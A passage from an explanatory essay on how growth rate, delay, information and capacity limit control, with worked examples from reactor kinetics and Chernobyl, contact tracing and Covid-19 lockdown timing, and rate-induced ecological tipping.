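Even with unlimited force and no delay, a controller has to keep learning about the state, and the data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate. Suppose the gardener knows only that the weed covers between 40 and 60 square metres, a range of 20. After one doubling time it covers between 80 and 120, a range of 40. If the crew then clears 50 square metres, the patch is between 30 and 70, which is still a range of 40. Clearing weed moves both ends of the range by the same amount, so only new information can narrow it. The answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patch is larger than 50, supplies one bit and at best halves the range to 20.

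One bit per doubling time, or *a*/ln 2 bits per unit of time, therefore only stops the uncertainty from growing. To reduce it, the controller needs more. The requirements for separate growing variables add up, as *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows for noisy communication. A gardener with one lake where the weed doubles every week and another where it doubles every fortnight needs more than 1.5 bits a week. Variables that shrink by themselves add nothing. The same minimum holds for a nonlinear process close to a resting state, though *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) stresses that bringing such a process back from far away is a different problem.

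*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) shows how many different messages must be available to stabilize a process when messages are sent at fixed intervals. If the process grows by a factor *g* between messages, that number is the smallest whole number greater than *g*. A yes or no each time is therefore enough when the process less than doubles between messages.

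Control at the minimum can be very rough. If disturbances add at most *B* between messages, a yes or no in each message can keep the deviation within *B*/(1 − *g*/2). That is 4*B* when *g* is 1.5, but 20*B* when it is 1.9. If the disturbances have no such cap, a rare large one can push the state outside the range the controller is considering. Kostina and colleagues' scheme therefore uses an occasional message to check that the state is still in range. If it isn't, the controller stops acting and searches ever larger ranges until it finds the state again. This works only because their controller can exert any force it needs when it resumes.

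The minimum data rate is usually small. The X-29's growth rate of 6 per second requires fewer than 9 bits a second, which a flight computer can easily handle. Delay and errors in the model are likely to cause trouble for a well-instrumented machine long before the data rate does.

Not knowing the growth rate is more serious. Suppose a deviation can grow by any factor from 1 to 3 between measurements, and the gardener measures it at exactly 10 square metres. Without a correction, it will be between 10 and 30 square metres at the next measurement. The best correction is to remove 20, which leaves an error of up to 10 in either direction, so the gardener has made no certain progress despite a perfect measurement. *Data Rate Limitations for Stabilization of Uncertain Systems over Lossy Channels* (Okano and Ishii, 2012) proves that beyond this degree of uncertainty no data rate is enough. Measuring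 and acting twice as often can help, because the deviation then grows by a factor of between 1 and about 1.7 each time, and the best correction leaves an error of less than 4.

Lost messages impose a similar limit. Okano and Ishii cite a result that a controller can steady a process known to double between messages only if fewer than one message in four is lost, however much each message contains. Steadying here means that the average squared deviation goes to zero. By their own formula, the limit is one in eight if the growth factor could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5. Their later paper, *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2018), shows that control generally requires more data when the growth rate is uncertain than when it is known to be the fastest in the possible range.

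An alarm can use fewer bits because its timing also carries information. If a sensor sends a message only when the deviation crosses a set line, the controller learns where the state was at that moment, even if the message contains almost nothing else. According to *The value of timing information in event-triggered control* (2016), any data rate above zero is enough when the delay is short enough. This advantage shrinks as the delay grows. Once the delay reaches about one doubling time, the timing no longer helps, and the sensor has to send more than the theorem's minimum.

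### From machines to institutions

Ashby's law of requisite variety is a simpler counting argument of the same kind. If a controller has only four responses to twelve disturbances that each require a different one, it cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below three. The data-rate theorem also accounts for time. A growing process keeps turning small unknown differences into large ones, so the controller must keep receiving enough information to choose between its responses.

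These counting arguments assume little about how the controller decides, so they can apply to an institution that is trying to stabilize a measurable quantity that grows at a known compound rate. An agency that gets one yes-or-no report a year about a quantity that doubles every three months receives one bit a year but needs more than four. A report with an accurate figure would supply far more information, but if it took six months to arrive, the quantity would have quadrupled by then.

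The limit *ad* < 1 and Bode's integral apply to institutions only by analogy. Both assume a linear process and a controller that follows a fixed rule, but officials change their rules, disagree and sometimes do nothing. The limits on human operators come from eyes and hands, and have no counterpart in a committee. The analogy with delay still suggests that when an agency responds to figures more than a doubling time old, stronger measures may only make the swings worse, and getting the figures sooner may help more.

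## How a nuclear chain reaction is kept slow enough to control

The limits on force, delay and information all tighten as a process grows faster, so one way to stay in control is to keep the growth slow. Nuclear engineers depend on this. A difference of less than 1 per cent in the number of neutrons determines whether a reactor's power takes most of a minute to double or multiplies by thousands in a second.

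### Prompt and delayed neutrons

A uranium nucleus that splits releases two or three neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. Engineers write *k* for the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. When *k* is 1, the power is steady. Reactivity, written *ρ*, is (*k* − 1)/*k*. When *k* is close to 1, this is roughly the fraction by which each generation outnumbers the last. At a reactivity of 0.001, a thousand neutrons lead to about 1,001 in the next generation.

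If a neutron generation lasted 0.0001 seconds and every neutron appeared immediately, a reactivity of 0.001 would make a reactor's power grow 2.7-fold every tenth of a second, or about 22,000-fold every second. But about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons appear later, when fragments of the split nuclei decay. Engineers call these neutrons delayed and the rest prompt. A training text by the International Atomic Energy Agency gives half-lives of 0.23 to 55.7 seconds for these fragments. For rough calculations, a single decay constant of 0.08 per second is good enough, which means an average wait of 12.5 seconds.

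These few late neutrons slow the whole reaction. At a reactivity of 0.001, a thousand neutrons lead to fewer than 995 prompt ones, so the prompt neutrons alone would die out. The reaction can grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons turn up. The reactor period *T* is the time the power takes to grow 2.7-fold, the same quantity as the time constant 1/*a*. With *β* for the delayed fraction and *λ* for the decay constant, it is roughly

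*T = (β − ρ)/(λρ)*

as long as *ρ* is well below *β*. For a reactivity of 0.001 this gives 69 seconds. If *ρ* exceeds *β*, the prompt neutrons can sustain the growth without waiting for the others. The reactor is then prompt critical, and its period is roughly

*T = Λ/(ρ − β)*

where *Λ* is the length of a generation. At a reactivity of 0.0075 this comes to 0.1 seconds. The table uses the full equation, which also covers the values in between, and leaves out a small jump in power when the reactivity first changes.

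| Reactivity | Period | Doubling time | Growth in one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 69 s | 48 s | 1.5 per cent |
| 0.003 | 15 s | 10 s | 7 per cent |
| 0.005 | 3.8 s | 2.7 s | 30 per cent |
| 0.0065 | 0.45 s | 0.31 s | 9-fold |
| 0.0075 | 0.095 s | 0.066 s | 36,000-fold |

When the reactivity of a steady reactor rises by 0.001, the power takes most of a minute to double. If the reactivity is already 0.0065, the same increase makes the power grow too fast for even the best operators in the tracking experiments, who could not stabilize a system with a time constant below 0.15 seconds.

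The constants vary between reactors. The *Supplement to Chapter 8 of Reactor Theory Fundamentals* (2004), another training text, also uses a decay constant of 0.08 per second, but gives a delayed fraction of 0.007 for fresh fuel and a neutron lifetime of 0.001 seconds. The IAEA text estimates the lifetime at 60 millionths of a second. The difference in lifetime hardly matters in the slow regime, where it changes the period by about a second at a reactivity of 0.001. At a reactivity of 0.0075, however, the period can be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.7 seconds, depending on the lifetime used.

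Enrico Fermi's team kept the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, well inside the slow regime when they started it in December 1942. They withdrew the last control rod in small steps, stopping to take measurements. At the end they let the power double every minute or two, which was slow enough for Fermi to check the rise on a slide rule, and they put the rods back when the power reached about half a watt. By the formula above, doubling every minute takes only about an eighth of the reactivity at which a reactor becomes prompt critical.

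### Chernobyl before the test

On 26 April 1986, Unit 4 of the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. It was an RBMK, a type of reactor that used graphite to slow neutrons and boiling water to carry away heat. Because the water in an RBMK mostly absorbs neutrons, reactivity and power rise when more of it turns to steam, and the extra heat makes still more steam. Other effects outweighed this feedback in normal operation, but not under the conditions that night.

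Stein used the Chernobyl accident as another example of an unstable system that people had failed to respect. Stein's account relies on a 1986 seminar and, like the first Soviet explanation, puts much of the blame on operators who broke the rules. The IAEA's safety advisory group accepted that explanation in 1986, but withdrew much of it in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) and put more weight on the reactor's design.

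The operators wanted to find out whether a turbine could keep the cooling pumps going as it spun down without steam. They began lowering the power early on 25 April, but the controller of the Kiev grid asked them to postpone the test, and the reactor ran at about half power until late that evening. At 00:28, as they switched from one automatic control system to another, the power dropped from about 500 megawatts to 30, roughly 1 per cent of full power. Stein attributes the drop to an operator who forgot to engage a control. The IAEA cites later reports that found no operator error as such and left the cause unknown.

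After a fall in power, a reactor accumulates xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons. To raise the power again, the operators had to withdraw most of the control rods, and even then they reached only 200 of the 700 megawatts the test plan called for. There was no rule against sustained running below 700 megawatts until after the accident, contrary to what Stein states.

A rule required the control rods in the core to absorb at least as many neutrons as 15 fully inserted rods would. The minimum became 30, the figure in Stein's account, only later. A calculation after the accident put the equivalent number just before the test at 8. The operators probably didn't know this, because the computer that worked it out was about 50 metres from the control desk and needed 10 to 15 minutes for each result. According to the IAEA, they also misunderstood the purpose of the rule. They thought the rods were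 there to help them even out the power across the core. They didn't know that steam added more reactivity when fewer rods were in, or that fully withdrawn rods could not stop the reaction quickly. The reactor had apparently run below the minimum for several hours the previous morning without incident.

Eight pumps were now running instead of the usual six. The water entered the core only about 3 degrees below boiling, so a small rise in power would produce a lot of steam.

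The operators had also switched off some of the automatic protection. Stein argues that the reactor would otherwise have shut down in time. The IAEA group found that the rules allowed most of what the operators had done, and required them to disable the circuit that shuts the reactor down when both turbines stop. Leaving that circuit on might have destroyed the reactor at the start of the test, because it would have inserted the same rods.

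### The shutdown that raised the power

At 01:23:04 the operators cut off the steam to the turbine, and four of the pumps began to slow. A Soviet commission, whose 1991 report the IAEA reprinted, found that the power did not rise during the next half minute and that nothing required anyone to intervene. The recordings do not support Stein's account, in which steam built up during this time and the automatic controls inserted their rods too slowly to stop the power from rising. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the commission could not establish.

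Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. It kept water out of the channel when the operators withdrew the absorber, which gave each rod a larger effect on the reactivity. But the graphite was shorter than the core, so when a rod was all the way up, 1.25 metres of water remained at the bottom of its channel. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out, and because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reactivity in the lower part of the core went up. In calculations cited by the commission, the effect of a shutdown depended on the rods already in the core. It strongly reduced the reactivity with the equivalent of 30 rods, but with 7 it increased the reactivity for the first eight seconds.

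The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in. Three seconds after the operator pressed the button, alarms indicated that the power had passed 530 megawatts and was rising too fast. After nine seconds, a signal indicated that a fuel channel had burst. The damage jammed the rods about halfway down. Boiling then spread through the core, adding still more reactivity, and the pressure lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover. In one simulation, the power grew either 31-fold or 64-fold in the first six and a half seconds, depending on differences of up to 20 per cent in the initial power distribution.

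Stein estimates from the final rise that the power grew at a rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, doubling every 0.35 to 0.46 seconds. With the constants used above, this corresponds to a reactivity just short of prompt critical. The heads of three Soviet institutes concluded that the accident ended in a prompt runaway, so the growth may have become faster still. Even at Stein's rate, the power could double about 40 times in the 18 seconds the rods needed. Once the power was rising that fast, the rods would probably have been too slow even if they had only absorbed neutrons.

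The IAEA group considers the rods the most likely final cause but doubts that anyone will ever know for certain. One Soviet design institute calculated that the rods' effect was too small to break the fuel, and suspected an additional disturbance, such as failing pumps. The commission didn't trust that calculation, partly because slight changes in the starting conditions altered the results so much. It found that the emergency system had probably been unable to shut the reactor down without damaging the core since about 00:30, almost an hour before the accident, but wanted further studies to confirm this. For the last 20 minutes before the accident, the power was steady at about 200 megawatts.

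A correction that begins by making things worse can create a problem that it is then too weak to solve. Suppose the gardener's boats scatter fragments of weed while the crew sets up, adding *h* square metres a day for *d* days, after which the crew clears up to *U* a day. Even if the lake was clean to begin with, the crew can clear it again only if

*h(e^(ad) − 1) < U*

If *h* equals *U*, setting up must take less than one doubling time. At a growth rate of 0.1 per day, the doubling time is about seven days, so if a crew needs eight days to set up, the weed it brings makes calling it worse than not calling it. The rods at Chernobyl had a worse effect than the boats because they increased the growth rate itself.

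### What the designers knew and changed

Engineers had discovered the fault in 1983, during the first start-ups of a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Chernobyl's own Unit 4. The chief designer told the other plants that there would be a limit on how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but nobody imposed it. The IAEA group found that people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never occur, much as Saab's engineers had judged that no pilot would fly the Gripen in the way that made it uncontrollable. But the commission pointed out that an automatic cut from full power could bring an RBMK into a similar state in about an hour, without any action by the operators.

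The designers had also wrongly calculated that the reactor would shut itself down if all the cooling water boiled away. Later calculations showed that the reactivity would instead rise by about five times the delayed fraction, far beyond prompt critical. Nobody had calculated or measured the effect of steam at less than half power.

After the accident, engineers installed up to 90 fixed absorbers in each RBMK and used richer fuel to compensate, which reduced the effect of steam. They replaced the control rods with ones that left no column of water at the bottom, and cut the insertion time from 18 seconds to 12. They also added 24 fast rods that can lower reactivity by more than twice the delayed fraction in under 2.5 seconds. At a period of 0.1 seconds, however, the power could in principle grow more than ten billion-fold in 2.5 seconds. Fast rods therefore protect a reactor only if its design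 keeps it out of the prompt regime, or if they start to act before it enters that regime.

Negative feedback can work faster than any control rod. Operators of TRIGA research reactors deliberately make them prompt critical to produce short pulses of neutrons. Their special fuel loses reactivity as it heats up, so the power rises sharply and then falls by itself. At Chernobyl, the feedback during a similar surge was positive, so the rising power increased reactivity further.

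The IAEA group holds that automatic systems must act as soon as a plant's safety is seriously threatened, without depending on quick action by the staff. Stock exchanges that halt trading automatically rely on similar reasoning. But an automatic shutdown must also start early enough and work from whatever state the process has reached. The commission found that in some conditions, by the time an RBMK's power reached the level that triggered a shutdown, serious damage to its fuel could no longer be prevented.

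The minimum number of control rods was only a written rule. No alarm sounded when the operators went below it, and nothing shut the reactor down. Stein criticised the designers for relying on written rules when they could have built the limit into the hardware, but was referring to a rule against running at low power, which did not exist. The commission found that where safety would have meant stopping the plant, the designers had tended to keep it running and leave the protection to the operators. After the accident, engineers added a control room display of the number of rods and required two keys to bypass the emergency system. The new minimum power of 700 megawatts, however, was set in the operating instructions.

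## When an epidemic outgrows the response

Engineers can design a reactor so that its power rises slowly, but a limited number of health workers have to slow an epidemic as it spreads. In a small outbreak, they test people with symptoms, isolate those who are infected, then trace and quarantine their contacts. While the tracers have time to spare, they remove a fixed share of the infections each day. Once they are all busy, they remove a fixed number each day.

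Suppose infections grow at 0.1 a day without tracing, and tracing removes 0.15 of them a day, up to 100 a day. If *x* people are infected, then

*dx/dt = 0.1x − min(0.15x, 100)*

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. The tracers reach full capacity at about 667 infections. Up to that point the outbreak shrinks at 5 per cent a day. Between 667 and 1,000 it still shrinks, but more slowly. Beyond 1,000, which is the gardener's limit *U/a*, it escapes.

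| Infections | Removed per day | Share removed | Growth rate (per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 45 | 15% | −5% |
| 667 | 100 | 15% | −5% |
| 900 | 100 | 11% | −1% |
| 1,100 | 100 | 9% | +1% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 5% | +5% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | +9% |

An outbreak of 900 infections falls to about 100 in 50 days. With the same policy and staff, an outbreak of 1,100 grows to about 15,800. Its growth speeds up because the contact tracers, already working as hard as they can, cover a shrinking share of the infections, even though the virus is no more infectious. The tracers couldn't have learned where the limit was from their record on small outbreaks, since they do equally well against 50 infections and 600.

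### Which outbreaks tracing can control

Extra staff help only if tracing can outpace the disease. That depends partly on the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows when this number is above 1. Its value in a population with no immunity and no countermeasures is called the basic reproduction number, *R₀*.

It also depends on how much transmission happens before people have symptoms, or without any, as Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) showed in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*. Call this share *θ*. If health workers isolate every patient perfectly as soon as symptoms appear, each patient has still infected *R₀θ* others on average. Isolation alone can therefore control the outbreak only if

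*θ < 1/R₀*

Isolation can contain a disease with an *R₀* of 3 only if less than a third of transmission happens early. In practice the limit is lower, because isolation is imperfect. If a tenth of transmission happens early, isolation has to prevent about three-quarters of the rest. Contact tracing raises the limit if health workers reach contacts quickly enough to quarantine some of them before they infect anyone.

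Smallpox and pandemic influenza both spread easily, but Fraser and colleagues concluded that smallpox and SARS, the respiratory disease that spread in 2003, are easier to control in this way than influenza. People with smallpox or SARS mostly infect others once they are visibly ill. They recommend measuring how much transmission happens without symptoms as a priority in any new outbreak.

### What happens at the capacity limit

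Fraser and colleagues assumed that there would be enough staff, so their condition does not depend on the number of patients. Contreras, Dehning and colleagues (2020), in *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate*, added a limit on staff to a model of the coronavirus in Germany. The model divides infected people into a traced group, who isolate, and a hidden group, who behave like everyone else. If health workers trace two-thirds of contacts without delay, they can keep the epidemic stable as long as people in the hidden group infect fewer than about 1.9 others each (95 per cent interval 1.42 to 2.70). With testing and isolation but no tracing, this threshold is about 1.4. The coronavirus had an *R₀* of about 3.3, so the public also had to reduce transmission by roughly 25 to 55 per cent, for example by wearing masks and keeping their distance.

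Contreras and colleagues then capped the number of contacts that tracers could follow up each day. They simulated returning holidaymakers bringing in 4,000 undetected infections, most of them within a week. The outbreak stayed under control when tracing reached its cap at 718 detected cases a day, but became uncontrolled when tracing reached its cap at 470. Even with the higher cap, control was lost if somewhat smaller waves of infected travellers arrived every six weeks, because cases from one wave were still high when the next came.

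In another simulation, people relaxed a little, and the hidden group's reproduction number rose from 1.8 to 2.0. Cases rose slowly for about 100 days until they reached the tracing cap, then surged. Officials looking for the cause in that week's behaviour would have found nothing, because behaviour had last changed more than three months earlier.

The cap is a simplification, because real tracers fall behind rather than stop work at a set number of cases. Contreras and colleagues argue that the delay eventually exceeds the four days or so between one infection and the next, and that tracing then no longer helps. If tracing became less effective gradually, the threshold would be less sharp, but the feedback would remain, because each case that tracers reach late produces more cases for them to trace.

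Scarselli, Budanur and colleagues (2020) reproduced this feedback in *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing* by simulating ten million individual people on a grid, each of whom meets four neighbours and one random stranger a day. Half of those infected have clear symptoms, and health workers find them at once. The neighbours of these symptomatic people quarantine and wait for one of 1,000 daily tests, but nobody can trace the strangers they met. Without testing, the final number of infections rises smoothly from zero as *R₀* rises above 1. With testing, the outbreak dies out as long as *R₀* is below about 2.5, but just above that roughly half the population catches the disease.

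At an *R₀* of 2.7, testing at first keeps the actual reproduction number only slightly above 1. Infections grow slowly until more people need tests than can get them. Some of those waiting infect others, who join the queue, and growth becomes faster than exponential. The share of positive tests rises at this point, but testing has already reached its limit.

Other models have a similar threshold. Lamata-Otín, Reyna-Lara and colleagues (2023), in *Collapse transition in epidemic spreading subject to detection with limited resources*, found that detection collapses at a second critical value of *R₀*, above 1, after which the disease spreads freely. *Disease-induced resource constraints can trigger explosive epidemics* (2015) found a sudden jump in infections when healing patients uses up limited resources. The evidence for these jumps comes mainly from models. Scarselli and colleagues point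 out that the acceleration is hard to observe in a real epidemic because overwhelmed testing no longer shows how many people are infected.

### Acting a week earlier

Researchers have estimated the harm from delay in the first wave of Covid-19 using counterfactual studies, which compare what happened with a simulation of what would have happened otherwise. *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* estimated rates of infection and recovery in Germany that imply an early exponential growth rate of about 0.29 a day. At that rate, infections more than quadruple in five days.

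Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, fitted a model of US counties to data on reported infections, deaths and people's movements between 15 March and 3 May 2020. They then simulated the same measures starting earlier. According to Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, starting one week earlier would have prevented 57 per cent of reported infections and 54 per cent of reported deaths by 3 May, and starting two weeks earlier would have prevented 89 per cent of both. The Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020), summarising an earlier version of the study, gives 55 per cent for deaths prevented by starting one week earlier, with a 95 per cent interval of 46 to 62.

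In England, the government advised people to limit their contacts on 16 March 2020 and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that this would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. It also found that a lockdown had become unavoidable by the time the UK's governments first considered one. In a statement on the Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, its chair, Heather Hallett, concluded that they "had no choice by then" because of their own acts and omissions. Earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. On this account, the governments could still have prevented many of the deaths after it was too late to avoid a lockdown.

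The figure of 23,000 comes from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They fitted a model to deaths, hospital records, test results and antibody surveys from seven English regions. In the model, locking down a week earlier reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (95 per cent interval 15,900 to 38,400), and locking down a week later raised them to 132,800 (91,900 to 180,700). The lockdown's end date mattered much less. Ending it two weeks earlier added an estimated 9,400 deaths by December, and the interval included zero.

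Arnold and colleagues used a much simpler method. They estimated how fast confirmed cases in England grew before the measures, under the voluntary measures and under lockdown, then recalculated the epidemic with both sets of measures starting earlier. They found that acting a week earlier would have prevented 74 per cent of cases and about 34,000 deaths by 1 June. Nearly all of this follows from the growth rate before the measures. Cases were rising by about 21 per cent a day, or 3.8-fold a week, so starting a week earlier leaves 74 per cent fewer.

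The same week would have shortened the lockdown from 69 days to 35. Under lockdown, cases fell by only 3 or 4 per cent a day, so it took five or six days to undo one day of unchecked growth.

### Did people act before the government?

Many people had changed their behaviour before the lockdown. Prospect's *Would an earlier lockdown have halved the death toll?* (2020) describes how its writer had taken the children out of school and barely left home for a week. If enough people did the same, the epidemic may have been shrinking before the government ordered anyone to stay at home.

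In *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, Wood and Wit (2021) tested this by rebuilding Knock and colleagues' model. The original let the trend in transmission change only at 12 dates, chosen to match government announcements and measures. Wood and Wit instead estimated from the data when the trend changed, and corrected the assumed times from infection to symptoms and from symptoms to hospital. In their version, the reproduction number probably fell below 1 some days before the lockdown. Separate estimates from death records and from a survey of when people's symptoms began agreed.

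Wood and Wit concluded that the original model gives no sound basis for estimating how many people would have died under a different timetable. It can't separate the effect of lockdown from the effects of earlier measures, spontaneous caution and the weather. They don't deny that lockdowns had an effect, but they think other measures may have done much more than Knock and colleagues suggest. They also warn that the economic damage from lockdowns may cause later deaths that a count of Covid deaths leaves out.

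A clarification from the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation partly answers this objection. *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) reports that the simulation behind the 23,000 figure moved the voluntary measures a week earlier as well as the lockdown. The figure therefore estimates the effect of doing everything sooner, and doesn't require the lockdown to have been the decisive step. But it also assumes that people's own caution would have come a week sooner. If they were staying at home because of a rising death toll, an earlier announcement might have changed their behaviour by less than the simulation assumes.

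Arnold and colleagues attribute the slowdown to government policy, arguing that an epidemic is unlikely to slow naturally while most people can still catch the disease. This makes immunity an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that people chose to be more cautious.

*Estimating time-dependent contact*, a model of the epidemic on both sides of the Irish border, found that earlier lockdowns would have substantially reduced hospital admissions in most scenarios. The results for starting the second lockdown a week earlier were inconclusive, and contacts had already been falling before that lockdown began. Pei and colleagues' study has a related weakness. The NCRC, a Johns Hopkins project that reviewed pandemic research, objected that the preprint lumped different measures together and that its results applied mostly to densely populated areas.

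The statistics regulator also objected to the statement in the Inquiry's summary that modelling "established" the reduction in deaths. The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the word was too definite, but replied that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence, not one model. It seems fair to separate the finding on timing from the estimate of deaths. If infections are growing when measures begin, beginning earlier should prevent some infections in that wave, whichever measure had the most effect. The number of deaths prevented is far less certain.

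Acting earlier in one wave can also leave more people susceptible to the next. Knock and colleagues note that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures also came sooner. If a society can sustain a measure only briefly, the earliest date may not be the best time to start it. But *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* points out that when an epidemic grows as fast as Covid-19 did at first, there is effectively no time to learn about the disease before deciding.

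### Getting control back

A lockdown can bring an outbreak back under control even after it has outgrown its tracers. It keeps people apart whether or not anyone knows who is infected, so it lowers the growth rate of an outbreak of any size. Suppose the outbreak in the first example has reached 15,800 infections, and a lockdown changes the growth rate from 0.1 a day to −0.05 while the tracers go on removing 100 infections a day. After 36 days, fewer than 1,000 infections remain, and the tracers can handle the rest. If the lockdown had begun ten days sooner, 21 days would have been enough. If the 36-day lockdown ends a day early, about 1,100 infections remain, and 50 days later there are 15,800 again.

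Scarselli and colleagues found a similar threshold when they simulated 30-day lockdowns in an outbreak with 10,000 infectious people and an *R₀* of 2. Lockdowns that reduced *R₀* by more than about 0.7 ended the outbreak. Slightly weaker ones brought cases down for a while, but too many remained for the testing system to handle, and a large part of the population eventually caught the disease. A lockdown could succeed without bringing *R₀* below 1, because testing could stop the spread once cases were low enough.

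Contreras and colleagues make the same case for a "circuit breaker", a short and fairly strict lockdown that brings cases back within contact tracers' capacity. They cite countries in Asia and the Pacific as examples of how political measures can restore control. But stronger measures are more burdensome, and Scarselli and colleagues stress that regaining control after the acceleration takes stricter measures than keeping it would have.

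England also regained control in the spring of 2020, regardless of how much the lockdown contributed. Knock and colleagues estimate that each infected person infected an average of 2.8 others at the start of the epidemic and 0.68 by mid-April. The country could later reopen its shops and schools, but about 48,600 people had died by 1 July.

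## Tipping points and changes that come too fast

Lakes, grazed land and ocean currents can settle into more than one lasting state. A small change in conditions can move them from one state to another, and undoing the change doesn't always return them. They can therefore be as hard to restore as an outbreak is to control once it has overwhelmed the response.

A weedy pond can behave this way. Suppose the pond covers 1,000 square metres. The weed grows at 0.1 per day at first and slows down as it runs out of open water, and a crew clears 10 square metres a day for as long as there is any weed. Then

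*dx/dt = 0.1x(1 − x/1000) − 10*

A patch smaller than 113 square metres disappears. A larger one spreads until it covers 887 square metres, where the crowded weed grows only as fast as the crew clears it. The pond therefore has two stable states, clear and overgrown, and after a small disturbance it returns to the one it was in. The basin of attraction of a stable state is the set of starting points that lead to it. Here the two basins meet at 113 square metres.

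In a clear pond, a crew half the size is enough, provided that no more than about 50 square metres of weed washes in at once. If the gardener dismisses this smaller crew and the weed takes over, rehiring it leaves 947 square metres of weed. A crew that clears 10 square metres a day leaves 887, and one that clears 20 leaves 724. Restoring the pond takes a crew that clears more than 25 square metres a day, five times the work that used to keep it clear. Once the weed has gone, the small crew is enough again. This is called hysteresis. The pond's state depends on past conditions as well as present ones, so reversing the last change is not enough to restore it.

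*Rate-Induced Tipping* (Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin, 2023) lists several real systems in which researchers have identified critical levels. Shallow, murky lakes lose their underwater plants above a certain nutrient concentration, forests turn to desert below a certain rainfall, and power grids black out above a certain consumption.

### Three ways to tip

*Tipping points and cascading transitions* gives Lenton and colleagues' formal definition of a tipping point as a critical value of some outside condition, past which a tiny disturbance causes a large change. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three ways a system can tip, only one of which requires a critical level.

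In bifurcation-induced tipping, conditions pass a level at which the stable state disappears or becomes unstable, so the system tips no matter how slowly conditions change. The pond's overgrown state disappears this way when the crew clears more than 25 square metres a day.

In noise-induced tipping, a random disturbance pushes the system out of its basin while conditions stay the same. A flood that washed 120 square metres of weed into the clear pond would do this, even with the larger crew at work.

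In rate-induced tipping, the stable state exists the whole time, but it moves as conditions change. If the stable state moves too fast, the system falls so far behind that it leaves that state's basin of attraction. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) compares this to a landscape of hills and valleys that shifts while the system stays roughly where it was.

Ashwin and colleagues stress that real events can combine all three.

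### When no level is unsafe

The simplest example of rate-induced tipping in Ashwin and colleagues' paper is

*dx/dt = (x + rt)² − m*

where *r* is the speed at which conditions change and *m* is a positive constant. If conditions stopped changing at any moment, the system would have a stable resting state at *x = −rt − √m*. The edge of its basin would be 2√*m* above that. The distance to the edge is the same at every moment, so no level of *rt* is more dangerous than any other.

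While conditions keep changing, the resting state moves downwards at speed *r*. But *x* can fall at a speed of at most *m*, because a square is never negative. Like the gardener's crew, the pull towards the resting state has a maximum. To see what follows, measure the system's position relative to the moving conditions by writing *y = x + rt*:

*dy/dt = y² − m + r*

This equation has a resting state only if *y²* can equal *m − r*, which requires *r* to be at most *m*, so the critical rate is *m*. At slower rates, the system follows the stable state at a fixed distance. If the rate is above *m*, the system eventually crosses the edge of the basin and runs away, even though a stable state would exist if conditions were held fixed at any moment.

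The table assumes *m* = 1 and a system that starts at rest. It shows how far the resting state can move at a steady speed before the system can no longer catch up, even if the resting state then stops.

| Speed *r* | Furthest safe distance | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | no limit | no limit |
| 1.01 | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| 1.1 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Instant jump | 2 | 0 |

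A change that is only 1 per cent too fast can continue for a long time before the system tips, so the fact that it hasn't tipped yet doesn't prove that the speed is safe. But a total movement of less than 2 is safe at any speed, because the starting point is still inside the final basin. Ashwin, Perryman and Wieczorek (2016), in *Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension*, proved more generally that no speed of change can tip a system with one variable if each basin along the way contains all the earlier resting states.

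The critical rate is lower for a system that has already been pushed away from its resting state. If it starts at *y* = 0.5, three-quarters of the way from the resting state to the edge of the basin, the critical rate falls from 1 to 0.75. Random disturbances during the change have a similar effect. In *Probability of noise and rate-induced tipping*, Ritchie and Sieber (2016) calculated how likely such disturbances are to tip a system whose conditions are changing at slightly less than the critical rate.

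The critical rate is also easy to overestimate. The pull peaks halfway to the edge of the basin and then falls to zero. Someone who measured how quickly the system recovers from small disturbances, and assumed that the pull keeps strengthening all the way to the edge, would put the critical rate at 4*m*, four times the true value.

A controller who asks only how far conditions can safely move will therefore be misled. In this model they can safely move any distance, but over a long distance they can't safely move faster than *m*. According to Wieczorek and colleagues, some nerve cells behave similarly. They can adapt to very high voltages that build up slowly, but fire when the voltage rises quickly. The cells then return to rest, so this kind of tipping is reversible.

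Wieczorek and colleagues also point out that a system can tip even when conditions change much more slowly than it recovers from disturbances, if a slight change in conditions moves its resting state a long way.

### Grazing animals and fast-growing plants

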